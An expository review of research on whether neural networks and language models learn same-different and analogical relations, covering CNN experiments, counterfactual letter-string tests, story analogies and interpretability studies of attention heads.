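Researchers noticed the problem in image networks well before these proofs. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained convolutional networks on 23 kinds of puzzle made of simple outline shapes. These networks pass small filters over the whole image, so they can recognise a feature wherever it appears. They did well on many puzzles about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes is in the middle, but worse on all the puzzles about whether shapes are the same. In the hardest puzzle, one shape had to be the mirror image of the other. People learned it from about six examples, while the best network was still close to chance after a million.

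Different puzzles used different pictures, so the pictures could have caused the gap. The researchers made one set of images, each with small patterns of black and white squares, and labelled it in two ways. The first label said whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other, and the second said whether any two were identical. The network learned the first label almost at once. With the second label, more than half of the training runs never rose above chance when the images were more than 60 pixels wide.

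Making the patterns bigger caused no such difficulty, although it greatly increases the number of possible patterns. The researchers think the network learned to subtract one region of the image from another and needed a separate filter for every arrangement of the two patterns, and a larger image allows far more arrangements. If they are right, the network did learn to compare, but only between particular pairs of locations.

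According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), others cited such results as evidence that networks of this type cannot learn the relation at all. Christina Funke and Judy Borowski got above 90 per cent with 50 layers, where the earlier study had used at most six, but they tested only on new images of the same kind. In *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?* (2021), Puebla and Bowers took a 50-layer network pretrained on photographs, trained it on 28,000 of the outline pictures and tested it on nine new drawing styles. It did well on styles close to the original, such as irregular polygons, and poorly on arrows, pairs of lines and shapes in random colours. Training on every style except the one being tested helped with most styles, but much less with these three. Puebla and Bowers concluded that the network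 relied on how similar the pictures looked.

In Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* (2021), researchers disagreed about whether CNNs would solve the same-different problem. Puebla said "it's very unlikely that CNNs are going to solve this problem" unless researchers added something else to them. Adam Santoro of DeepMind replied that a lack of evidence that they can does not necessarily mean they can't.

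Later work mostly supports Santoro. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, confirmed that networks trained from scratch on outline squiggles stay at chance when tested on new squiggles. They then took a transformer pretrained on captioned photographs and fine-tuned it on 6,400 pictures of squiggles. It averaged 97.8 per cent accuracy on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, although one of the five training runs did much worse.

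The choice of training pictures mattered a great deal. When the same model was fine-tuned on photographs of objects, it got every new photograph right but was at chance on squiggles. Two photographs can differ in colour and texture as well as shape, and the transformers generally compared colour and texture. Squiggles differ only in shape, so a model trained on them can't use that shortcut.

The same small networks that failed in 2018 can also learn the relation if the method of training changes. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, used the ten drawing styles and trained the networks in two ways on exactly the same images. With ordinary training, they were at chance on nearly all styles. The other method was metalearning, in which the images come in small groups, each from a single style. A group has four to ten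 labelled practice images and three query images. The network takes a step on the practice images,

φ = θ − α∇L_practice(θ)

and training then adjusts the original weights θ so that the loss on the queries, L_query(φ), becomes small. Ordinary training rewards a network for doing better on the images it has just seen. Here it is rewarded only if what it learns from some images helps with others. The angles of a particular shape rarely help with another shape, but whether two shapes match always does.

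A six-layer network trained this way was almost perfect on new images in all ten styles. When the researchers left one style out of training, it scored about 95 per cent or more on that style in seven of the ten cases. The exceptions were arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, where it still beat the much larger networks that Puebla and Bowers had tested. It was presumably also given a few labelled images of the new style before answering, which an ordinarily trained network isn't. The result fits Irie and Lake's view that networks lack incentive and practice more than they lack a mechanism. The networks were still not quick learners, since the training set had 70,000 to 130,000 images.

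### When does a network start to use the relation?

If incentive matters, the training data should matter too, because varied data make shortcuts less useful. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this on the ABA and ABB rules. They trained networks from scratch on prompts with one complete example and the start of another, such as "li na na wo fe", but with arbitrary tokens instead of syllables. The network had to supply the next token, here "fe". To succeed on new prompts, it had to work out the rule from a single example.

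A network can answer correctly without using the relation, so Li and Webb also tested its internal workings. While processing a prompt, a network holds a list of numbers for each token at each layer. Li and Webb averaged these lists at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. The difference between the two averages represents the rule without the particular tokens. They then gave the network a new ABB prompt and added the difference at the third token, in every layer at once, without changing the prompt. If the network now answered "wo", as the ABA rule requires, they counted a flip. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer switched from one rule to the other, in either direction. A high flip rate means the network represents the rule in a form that does not depend on the tokens, and uses that representation to answer.

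With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the flip rate was near 0 per cent after training on 200 prompts and 100 per cent after training on 100,000 or more. The near-zero rate is weak evidence about shortcuts in particular, because those networks had memorised their training prompts and could not solve new ones. The 200 prompts could also contain at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens, so nearly every test prompt included a token the network had never trained on. The network could infer a rule from one example, but only after training on 100,000 prompts.

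In a clearer test, Li and Webb varied how strongly each token was tied to one role. If "ga" and "li" always play the part of A in training and "ti" and "na" always play B, the network can tell the rule from the third token alone, without comparing anything. The flip rate fell from 98 per cent, when tokens could fill either role, to near 0 when every token was tied to one. All the networks were still almost perfect on new prompts like those in training. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test, networks with a vocabulary of 100 and fully tied tokens failed, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

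Vocabulary size had a similar effect. The flip rate was 0 per cent with 50 tokens, 5 per cent with 100 and close to 100 per cent with 500 or more. Li and Webb say only that the alternative solution is based on simple statistics, but it may be a lookup table. With 50 tokens, there are only 4,900 possible opening examples (50 × 49 pairs for each of two rules), so two million training prompts would show each one about 400 times. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million, so the same number of prompts could cover at most 1 per cent.

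With larger vocabularies, networks passed the reversed-role test even when training had tied every token to a role. They could still have learned the shortcut, but it required a separate fact about each token, whereas the relation is a single rule for all of them. Variety seems to work partly by making shortcuts harder to learn, even where it doesn't rule them out.

More rules also helped. At a vocabulary of 100, the flip rate was 5 per cent with two rules and 95 per cent with ten. The two rules were three-token patterns and the ten were five-token patterns, such as ABABA and ABCCC, so the longer patterns may account for some of the difference.

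Li and Webb took these measurements when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. When they kept training the networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95 per cent accuracy. A network with two layers instead of the standard twelve took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was 96 per cent as soon as it did. This suggests that only the larger network had enough capacity for the shortcut.

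However, longer training does not always help. In the logic problems of Lazić and colleagues, several networks with the copying mechanism could handle a new symbol early in training but later lost the ability. Only the network with the largest vocabulary, 9,600 symbols, kept it. The two studies differ in several ways. For example, Lazić and colleagues used weight decay and tested on symbols missing from the training data.

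Li and Webb then looked for the part of a transformer that makes this possible. In the standard version, they found attention heads that mark the role of the third token by attending to the earlier token it repeats. They changed three design features that might matter, one at a time, and the flip rate was still between about 90 and 100 per cent. A plain fully connected network with no attention reached 100 per cent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many steps as the transformer to solve the task. Its flip rate also fell as tokens became tied to roles.

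A repeat of the comparison used a different task, in which a network reads something like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". An equivalent swapping test gave 100 per cent for both types of network, but the transformer's rate fell to 44 per cent when every token was tied to one role.

The flip rate is weaker evidence for the plain network than for the transformer. A plain network does not keep a separate list of numbers for each token, so Li and Webb had to add the difference to its whole internal state. Their test shows that this state contains a representation of the rule that works across tokens, but not that the network assigns a role to the third token. They say it is still an open question how the network works inside. Even so, premise 2 is too strong if it means that such networks cannot learn a step that finds the relation.

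### Why the proof still holds

The proof that a fully connected network cannot learn "same" for new letters applies only to symbols that never occur in training. It is compatible with Li and Webb's result, in which a plain network learned to tell ABA from ABB. Li and Webb drew their test prompts from the same vocabulary as the training prompts. With five million training prompts and 10,000 tokens, each token appeared about 500 times at each position, so the test prompts were new combinations of familiar tokens.

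Their network also used the same embedding for a token at every position, so the proof would not cover it even if the tokens were new. The reversed-role test suggests that sharing embeddings in this way matters. With 10,000 tokens, the plain network passed that test perfectly even when each token had kept one role throughout training, so that a token from the B group had never appeared in fourth place. In a network with separate inputs for each position, swapping the fourth-place inputs of two such tokens would not change any training example. By the same argument as for CC and CD, that network could not learn to repeat whichever of the two tokens the test put in fourth place. Li and Webb's network could, presumably because it had learned each token's embedding from the positions where the token did appear.

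## Do language models see a relation when the material is unfamiliar?

A large language model has trained on far more varied data than the networks in those experiments, which should make it more likely to use relations. But its training text also contains many puzzles, so it might solve a new one only because it resembles old ones. To test whether a model is using the relation, researchers take a familiar kind of puzzle and keep the relation but change the material, so that the puzzle no longer looks much like anything in the training data.

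### One example, in letters

The usual material is letter strings, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed in the 1980s. In a typical problem, abc becomes abd, and the solver has to say what ijk becomes. Most people say ijl, because d follows c in the alphabet and l follows k. The rule "replace the last letter with d" also fits the example but gives ijd, so a solver needs some bias towards relations to prefer ijl. Researchers call these problems "zero-shot" because the solver sees no other solved problem first, but the solver still has to learn each rule from a single example.

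*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared GPT-3 with 57 students on such problems. The problems used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with the next one, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string. Some also changed the format. For example, a solver shown abc becoming abd had to apply the same change to "cold cool warm" (the answer is "cold cool hot"). GPT-3 did better than the students on average. Both did worse as the number of format changes increased, and they tended to do poorly on the same types of problem.

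These problems use the ordinary alphabet, which GPT-3 had met countless times. In 2023 Damian Hodel and Jevin West tried a scrambled one:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

Suppose the alphabet is reordered so that n follows t and s follows c. If bfzt becomes bfzn, then pdic becomes pdis, because the last letter moves forward one step. In a harder version, the last letter moves two steps. If qahv becomes qahm, the last letter has moved from v past g to m, so kwbf becomes kwbt, because t is two steps after f.

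*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term "counterfactual tasks" for variants like these. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on them as on the originals, while one whose procedure is tailored to the usual conditions should do worse.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran the test systematically in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet or replacing it with a list of symbols. Across all the alphabets, people got 75.3 per cent of the problems right, GPT-3 48.8 per cent, GPT-3.5 35.0 per cent and GPT-4 45.2 per cent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse when letters moved and worse again with symbols. Of people's wrong answers, 39 per cent followed another valid rule, like the one that gives ijd, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's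 and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' earlier success may have come from similar sequences in their training data and not from abstract analogy.

People's advantage was large only on simple problems. When Lewis and Mitchell added one change of format to each problem in a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), people's accuracy dropped to 36 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-4.

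### Was it only the counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu proposed another explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a model must count along a scrambled alphabet to find each letter's position, and language models count badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and it used code to look up the positions without being told to. In the two-step problem above, qahv is 13 14 15 16 and qahm is 13 14 15 18, so the rule is to add 2 to the last number. Applying this rule to kwbf, or 4 5 6 7, gives 4 5 6 9, which is kwbt.

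When GPT-4 could run code, it did about as well as people. Without code it got 21.7 per cent right, and the version that could run code got 22.5 per cent when told not to. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped, but much less than code did. When Webb and colleagues asked it how many steps apart two letters were, it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time. The problems had been public since 2023, so GPT-4 could have been trained on them, but the preprint of the reply reports nearly identical results with code on a second, newly invented alphabet.

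Lewis and Mitchell replied that solving these problems doesn't require knowing that b is the sixth letter of a scrambled alphabet, only what "next" means in the alphabet given. Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed letter-string problems to involve no arithmetic. The models also seemed to understand the scrambled alphabets, since GPT-4 could name the next letter almost without error.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because naming the letter after v means taking a known step. An analogy problem first requires working out the step from v to m, and GPT-4 was very bad at that.

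The code experiment shows that GPT-4 could infer a rule from one example and apply it to new strings, provided they were in a form it could handle. It does not show that GPT-4 could see the relation in the unfamiliar material, because the code converted that material into ordinary numbers, a very familiar sequence. Webb and colleagues point out that people also solve problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so unprompted. This is a fair defence of GPT-4 as a problem solver, but it does not explain why people could solve the problems without the conversion.

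Other results suggest that counting was only part of the difficulty. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave simple letter-string analogies to adults, children aged seven to nine and four models, using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

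| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Two of the four models did better than the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did this well in all three alphabets, so for that model, trouble with positions cannot easily explain the drop from 68 to 46 per cent. However, the models could use at most ten tokens per answer, so they had no room to reason in writing.

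Lewis and Mitchell also found that an unfamiliar layout made GPT-4 worse at digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids in which the digits follow a rule and the solver fills in a blank. When the blank could be anywhere, instead of always at the bottom right, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, although it could say where the blank was. People's accuracy rose from 72 to 77 per cent. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference for GPT-4 or people.

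### Scrambled alphabets in 2026

All these models are now old. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested newer ones on the same scrambled alphabet. Each model configuration received 1,200 problems, half with one-step changes and half with two-step changes. The scores are percentages.

| Model | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17 | 97.33 |
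| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

Four of the five models did better on the two-step problems than the people Webb and colleagues had tested, who got 51.5 per cent right, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. Long and colleagues describe no code execution in their set-up, so GPT-5.4 seems to keep track of the positions by reasoning in text. Even at its lowest effort setting, it got 89.33 per cent of the one-step problems right.

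The other models' errors were concentrated in particular tasks. Several of these models did worst at repairing a string with one wrong letter. On the two-step version of this task, Kimi-K3 scored 48 per cent, GLM-5.3 scored 7 per cent and Qwen3.8-27B scored 3 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst at sorting, scoring 30 per cent.

Some of these errors may follow a different valid rule. Long and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected one exactly, and these two tasks often allow a second rule. For example, changing xklyw to xylkw both sorts the string and swaps its second and fourth letters. For hrqaj, sorting gives jrqah and swapping gives haqrj. Webb and colleagues found that all ten of GPT-4's errors on the two-step repair task followed a valid alternative rule. The same may be true of the newer models' errors, but Long and colleagues did not check.

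The high scores also warrant caution because the test uses a single scrambled alphabet, which had been online for years along with the problems. Unlike Webb and colleagues, Long and colleagues did not guard against memorisation by trying a new alphabet. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores on every task make memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how it would do with other alphabets or with problems that combine several changes. The models also had unequal computing budgets, so the ranking is only a rough guide to ability.

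Small models can struggle even with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested a small Gemma and a small Qwen model. With two examples in the prompt, both could usually replace the last letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. They did much worse at replacing the first letter with the one that precedes it in the alphabet, and Gemma got that letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time.

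### Relations between meanings

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, tested relations that depend on the meaning of words by pairing words with rows of symbols. In one problem, "horse" goes with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks, and the task is to find what goes with "human". The number of symbols is the number of legs, and mammals get asterisks, so the answer is two asterisks. The best model matched people across all problems of this kind, and beat them when two properties mattered at once.

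In another set, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, so "oval" should go with c c. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 405B did not do significantly worse than people. But when the researchers changed the order of the rows, all three models did much worse, and people did not. When the researchers replaced the shapes with unrelated words, so that only the symbols followed a pattern, people's scores fell by about 15 percentage points, Claude 3's by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60. Both models could complete the symbols when there were no words, so they evidently saw the pattern but could not ignore the irrelevant words.

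### Stories that share a plot but little else

Researchers can use stories to set surface similarity against relational structure. In one of the 18 problems that Webb, Holyoak and Lu used, a mule called Julius sees some pears that look rotten. He wants to check whether they are, but he can't reach them. Solvers choose which of two other stories is the better analogy. Both are about Cindy, who sees some records she can't afford. In one, she thinks the records look bad and wants to buy them to check. In the other, she wants the records but decides they are probably boring after finding that she can't afford them. Only the first has the same chain of causes as the mule's story.

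When Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test, GPT-4 got 86 per cent of these right and people got 78 per cent. But GPT-4 chose correctly every time the right story came first and only 72 per cent of the time when it came second. The order made no difference to people. The right stories also tended to follow the original sentence by sentence. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded them, GPT-4 dropped to 72 per cent and people to 70 per cent. The test used only 18 stories, so the difference between the two drops may be due to chance.

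*ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger test, with 1,096 problems based on short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs such as "no pain, no gain". Two stories are analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. A story is "near" if it also resembles the original in its characters, actions or setting, and "far" if it does not. The solver reads the original and picks the analogous story from two candidates, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

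| Analogous story | Wrong story | People | GPT-4 | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | 98.6 | 94.0 | 84.3 |
| Near | Near | 97.2 | 92.5 | 71.5 |
| Far | Far | 96.8 | 57.1 | 12.6 |
| Far | Near | 91.4 | 29.1 | 1.0 |

Sentence-BERT, in the last column, is a program that picks the story with the more similar text. Its score of 1 per cent is expected, because Sourati and colleagues had used the same program to choose far analogies that were as unlike the original as possible. That explanation does not apply to GPT-4, which chose the story with the similar surface 71 per cent of the time when surface and structure matched different stories. The human scores come from only two research assistants on 120 problems, but the gap between the human and model scores is far too wide for that to matter much.

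With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gained almost 10 percentage points on far analogies but lost much of their accuracy on near ones. GPT-4 changed only slightly. The examples seem to have made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rely less on surface similarity without helping them recognise the shared message.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, used the ARN stories to test newer models and to ask whether a model might represent an analogy internally but fail to report it. They made the task harder by having models rank twenty candidate stories for each original. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if every analogous story ranks ahead of all the others. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82. Two small Llama 3 models scored about 0.35, roughly what guessing would give, since they put an analogous story ahead of a wrong one only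 about half the time.

To see what the Llama models encode, McGovern and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that does the ranking itself using a model's internal numbers. It also scored about 0.35, so these small models show little sign of hidden knowledge about which stories are analogous.

A second task, finding phrases with parallel construction in Augustine's Latin sermons, seemed to give the opposite result. A probe of the 1-billion-weight Llama scored 0.93, but the model's own answers scored only 0.18. McGovern and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can encode something it cannot use. But parallel phrases are usually close together, and a program that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The probe may have picked up little more than distance, so its score is poor evidence that the model had recognised the parallels.

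The 2026 story scores can't be compared with the earlier ones, because ranking twenty stories is a different task from choosing between two, and McGovern and colleagues did not test people. They also mixed near and far stories in each ranking, so the average of 0.82 doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 still ranks a wrong story too high when it resembles the original.

The strongest models can now solve problems in unfamiliar alphabets, so it is wrong to say that language models in general cannot extract a relation from one example in new material. GLM-5.3 still fails on most of the two-step problems, and the small Llama models do no better than guessing on stories. It is still unclear how much the presentation of a problem affects the strongest models. Moving a blank, reordering the rows of a problem and rewording the right answer hurt GPT-4's performance, but neither Long and colleagues nor McGovern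 and colleagues made these changes.

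## What inside a transformer turns examples in the prompt into a rule?

A model's weights do not change while it reads a prompt. If it can continue a pattern it has never seen, then something it acquired in pretraining must extract the pattern from the examples. According to Premise 2, neural networks have no such step. Researchers have tested this premise on pretrained models by comparing what the models learn from a prompt with what they learn from training, and by looking for the parts that extract the pattern.

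### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, the same facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One set of facts described invented celebrities, such as a Daphne Barrington who directed a certain film. For the celebrities in the test, the sentences always gave the name before the description. In the test, the model saw the description and had to pick the right name out of four.

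With the facts in the prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, which is much worse than guessing. It always picked a name that had followed a description in the training sentences, and the right names never had. Before either treatment, its accuracy was close to chance, so these celebrities were new to it.

Other tests used nonsense words. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Given "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", it had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Putting the facts in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning on the yomp problems, but its advantage was smaller on the femp problems. Lampinen and colleagues suspected the nonsense words were the cause, so they replaced the names in the earlier celebrity test with nonsense. Accuracy with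 the facts in the prompt fell substantially. The ability to use facts in a prompt therefore depends partly on how familiar the material is, as the letter-string results also suggested.

The gap also narrowed when the facts formed a larger system. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 real categories, such as dogs and mammals, and replaced all the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense. After fine-tuning on articles about this hierarchy, the model reversed some facts correctly, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusions. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better overall. Neither method helped much when the model had only one fact about a category.

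In a preliminary test of learning a procedure, the model had to apply an invented operation that resembles differentiation and turns, for example, 35ˣ into x³⁵. With only a few worked examples, putting them in the prompt also generally worked better here than fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning improved with more examples, while the results from the prompt hardly changed.

Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve the training data. They asked a model to write down what followed from the facts, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax", and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data was nearly as accurate on the celebrities as putting the facts in the prompt, and more accurate in many of the other tests. The added sentences all followed from the original facts. The model had failed to draw these conclusions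 after fine-tuning on the original facts alone, but drew them easily when the facts were in the prompt.

These experiments used only one family of models, and the results varied with model size. A smaller version, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests with examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

### Attention and the induction head

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position in the prompt to another. Each attention head turns the numbers at every position into three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. The query at position i is multiplied with the key at each earlier position j, and at i itself, to give the weights

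wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists and softmax makes the weights positive and gives them a sum of 1. The head then adds Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ to the numbers at position i. Queries and keys therefore determine where a head gets its information, and values determine what it copies.

An induction head uses this to continue a repeated sequence. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". An earlier head has marked each word with the word before it, so "Sally" is marked "comes after Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches that mark, and the head copies "Sally". These heads appear quite suddenly during training, at the same time as a sharp drop in the model's errors. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes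 their copying as "largely content-independent", because it works for almost any pair of words.

An induction head can copy a sequence that has appeared only once in the prompt, which is a form of learning from one example. But it works only if the current token has occurred before. In "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe", the syllable "fe" is new, so the head has no earlier "fe" to look back to and copy what followed.

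### Three stages in Llama3-70B

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism that does solve this problem in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Their prompts contained two complete examples of ABA or ABB and the start of a third, all made of randomly chosen English tokens. The model gave the right token 95 per cent of the time. They concluded that three kinds of attention head solve the problem. In their account, the process works as follows, with syllables in place of their tokens.

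1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, act at the third syllable of each complete example. In "ga ti ga", the query from the last "ga" matches the key of the first "ga". The head copies the position of that earlier syllable within its example and mostly leaves out which syllable it was. The last "ga" now carries a mark that means "same as the first", which Yang and colleagues treat as the symbol A. In "li na li", the last "li" gets the same mark.
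2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the missing syllable. They attend to the third syllables of the complete examples and copy their marks. The end of the prompt now carries the prediction that an A comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, use that prediction to attend to the syllable that plays the part of A in the unfinished example. This is "wo", which they copy as the answer.

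With ABB examples, the symbol abstraction heads would attend to the second syllable, the mark would be B, and the retrieval heads would copy "fe". This resembles how a computer program stores a variable and later looks up its value.

### Evidence that the heads do this

Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening in the model's workings. They chose pairs of prompts such as these:

| Prompt | Rule | Right answer |
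|---|---|---|
| ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe | ABA | wo |
| ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo | ABB | wo |

The third syllables are the same in both prompts, "ga" and "li", and so is the answer. Only the roles differ. Yang and colleagues ran the model on the second prompt, saved the output of one head at the third syllables, and put it in place of that head's output while the model processed the first prompt. If the head passes on syllables, this should change nothing. If it passes on roles, the model should now treat the first prompt as ABB and answer "fe", which is the answer to neither prompt. They measured the effect of each swap as

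s = [f*(fe) − f*(wo)] − [f(fe) − f(wo)]

where f is the score the model gives each possible next token and f* is that score after the swap.

Swaps in early layers had this effect mainly at the third syllables, and swaps in middle layers had it at the end of the prompt. To find retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts that followed the same rule but had their last two syllables switched, so the right answers were "wo" and "fe". With these pairs, swaps in later layers carried over the other prompt's answer. In each case, a fairly small number of heads accounted for the effect.

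These heads also attended to the positions that the explanation predicts. When Yang and colleagues switched off the heads one by one, starting with those that had the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started instead with the heads in the same layers that had the smallest effects, the probability reached zero only after they had switched off almost all of the model's heads. This is good evidence that the model needs these heads for the task, although it does not show that the heads do nothing else.

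The symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads. Yang and colleagues scored every head on both functions and found a correlation of only 0.13 between the scores. The symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with scores for producing function vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the task a prompt demonstrates. Adding a function vector to a model's internal state can make the model perform the task without any examples.

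That overlap is also a reason for caution. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites earlier evidence that function vectors can change a model's behaviour and still depend on the format of the prompt. Yang and colleagues' swaps show that the heads control the answer, but all their prompts had the same layout, so the swaps cannot show that the heads represent the rule the same way in every layout. The main swapping experiments also used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

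Yang and colleagues found that the marks are not fully abstract either. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the roles were the same, but they still contained some information about the particular token. They suggest this might explain why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason. Transformers can also use a different circuit. Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads in their small transformers but no sign of the later two kinds, and those networks applied the rule by rotating their internal representation of the two candidate tokens.

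### Finding which things correspond

In the ABA task, the order of the syllables shows which ones correspond, but most analogies have no such cue. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial world to see how a transformer could work out the correspondence. The world had 20 things in two sets of ten. Every ordered pair within the first set had a relation, drawn at random from 10,000 possible relations. The second set had the same relations between its members, so each thing in the first set had exactly one counterpart in the second.

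The networks trained on three kinds of fact. Some gave a single relation, such as "thing 1, relation 52, thing 4". Others chained two relations together, and the rest used a special symbol to link a thing to its counterpart. Minegishi and colleagues held back a tenth of the chains and a tenth of the counterparts for testing. A one-layer network first memorised the training facts, then learned to complete the held-back chains, and only later could name the held-back counterparts.

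Holding back a tenth of ten counterparts leaves only one to test, which a network could in principle find by elimination. But elimination would work equally well with fewer relations, and with only 100 relations the networks never learned to name missing counterparts. This suggests that they did use the relations. Each set has 90 ordered pairs. With 10,000 relations, almost every pair has a relation of its own, which makes its members easy to recognise in the other set. With 100, more than half the pairs share their relation with another pair.

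The ability was fragile in other ways. It did not emerge when Minegishi and colleagues held back 90 per cent of the counterparts, or when they removed too many of the basic facts. With 1,000 relations, networks acquired it and then lost it with further training. Accuracy also fell steadily as they randomly changed more of the relations in the second set, which made the match between the two sets inexact, as it usually is in real analogies.

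Larger networks were not reliably better. Minegishi and colleagues varied the width, which is how many numbers the network uses for each token. At a width of 64, networks almost never learned to find counterparts. They did better at 128 and 256, but worse again at 512. Their ability to chain relations, however, improved steadily with size. Networks with more layers also did worse at first, but Minegishi and colleagues caution that the training settings may be the cause, because deeper networks did well once the researchers adjusted the learning rate (the step size η in training). They report no such adjustment for the wider networks, so the training settings could explain those results too.

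### A mapping that works by addition

Minegishi and colleagues also examined how the successful networks represented the two sets. At the start of training, the embeddings had no particular arrangement. By the time a network could find counterparts, the two sets had taken on similar shapes. To measure this, they added up the squared distances between things and their counterparts,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

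where hᵢ and hⱼ are the embeddings of a thing and its counterpart. E fell substantially before the networks became good at finding counterparts.

An example shows why the shapes matter. Suppose a network places three things at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the counterparts of the first two at (3, 1) and (4, 1). Both counterparts lie 3 to the right and 1 up, so the network can represent "counterpart of" as adding (3, 1). If the relations have given the second set the same shape as the first, the third counterpart is at (3, 3), and adding (3, 1) to (0, 2) finds it even though that fact was not in the training data. If the second set has a different shape, the third counterpart is somewhere else and the sum gives the wrong point.

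The trained networks seemed to do something similar in many more dimensions. The special symbol attended to the thing in question, and its embedding pointed increasingly in the direction from things to their counterparts. Both changes accompanied better performance.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same signs in Gemma 2, a pretrained model from Google. In their prompt, 1 has relation a to 2 and relation b to 3, 6 has relation a to 4 and relation b to 7, and 1 corresponds to 6. The model had to predict what 3 corresponds to, and the 2-billion-weight version gave the right answer, 7, a probability of 0.74. In the later layers, the internal representations of counterparts moved closer together as the right answer became more probable. Llama models showed the same pattern, as did a larger Gemma on 868 analogy questions in ordinary language.

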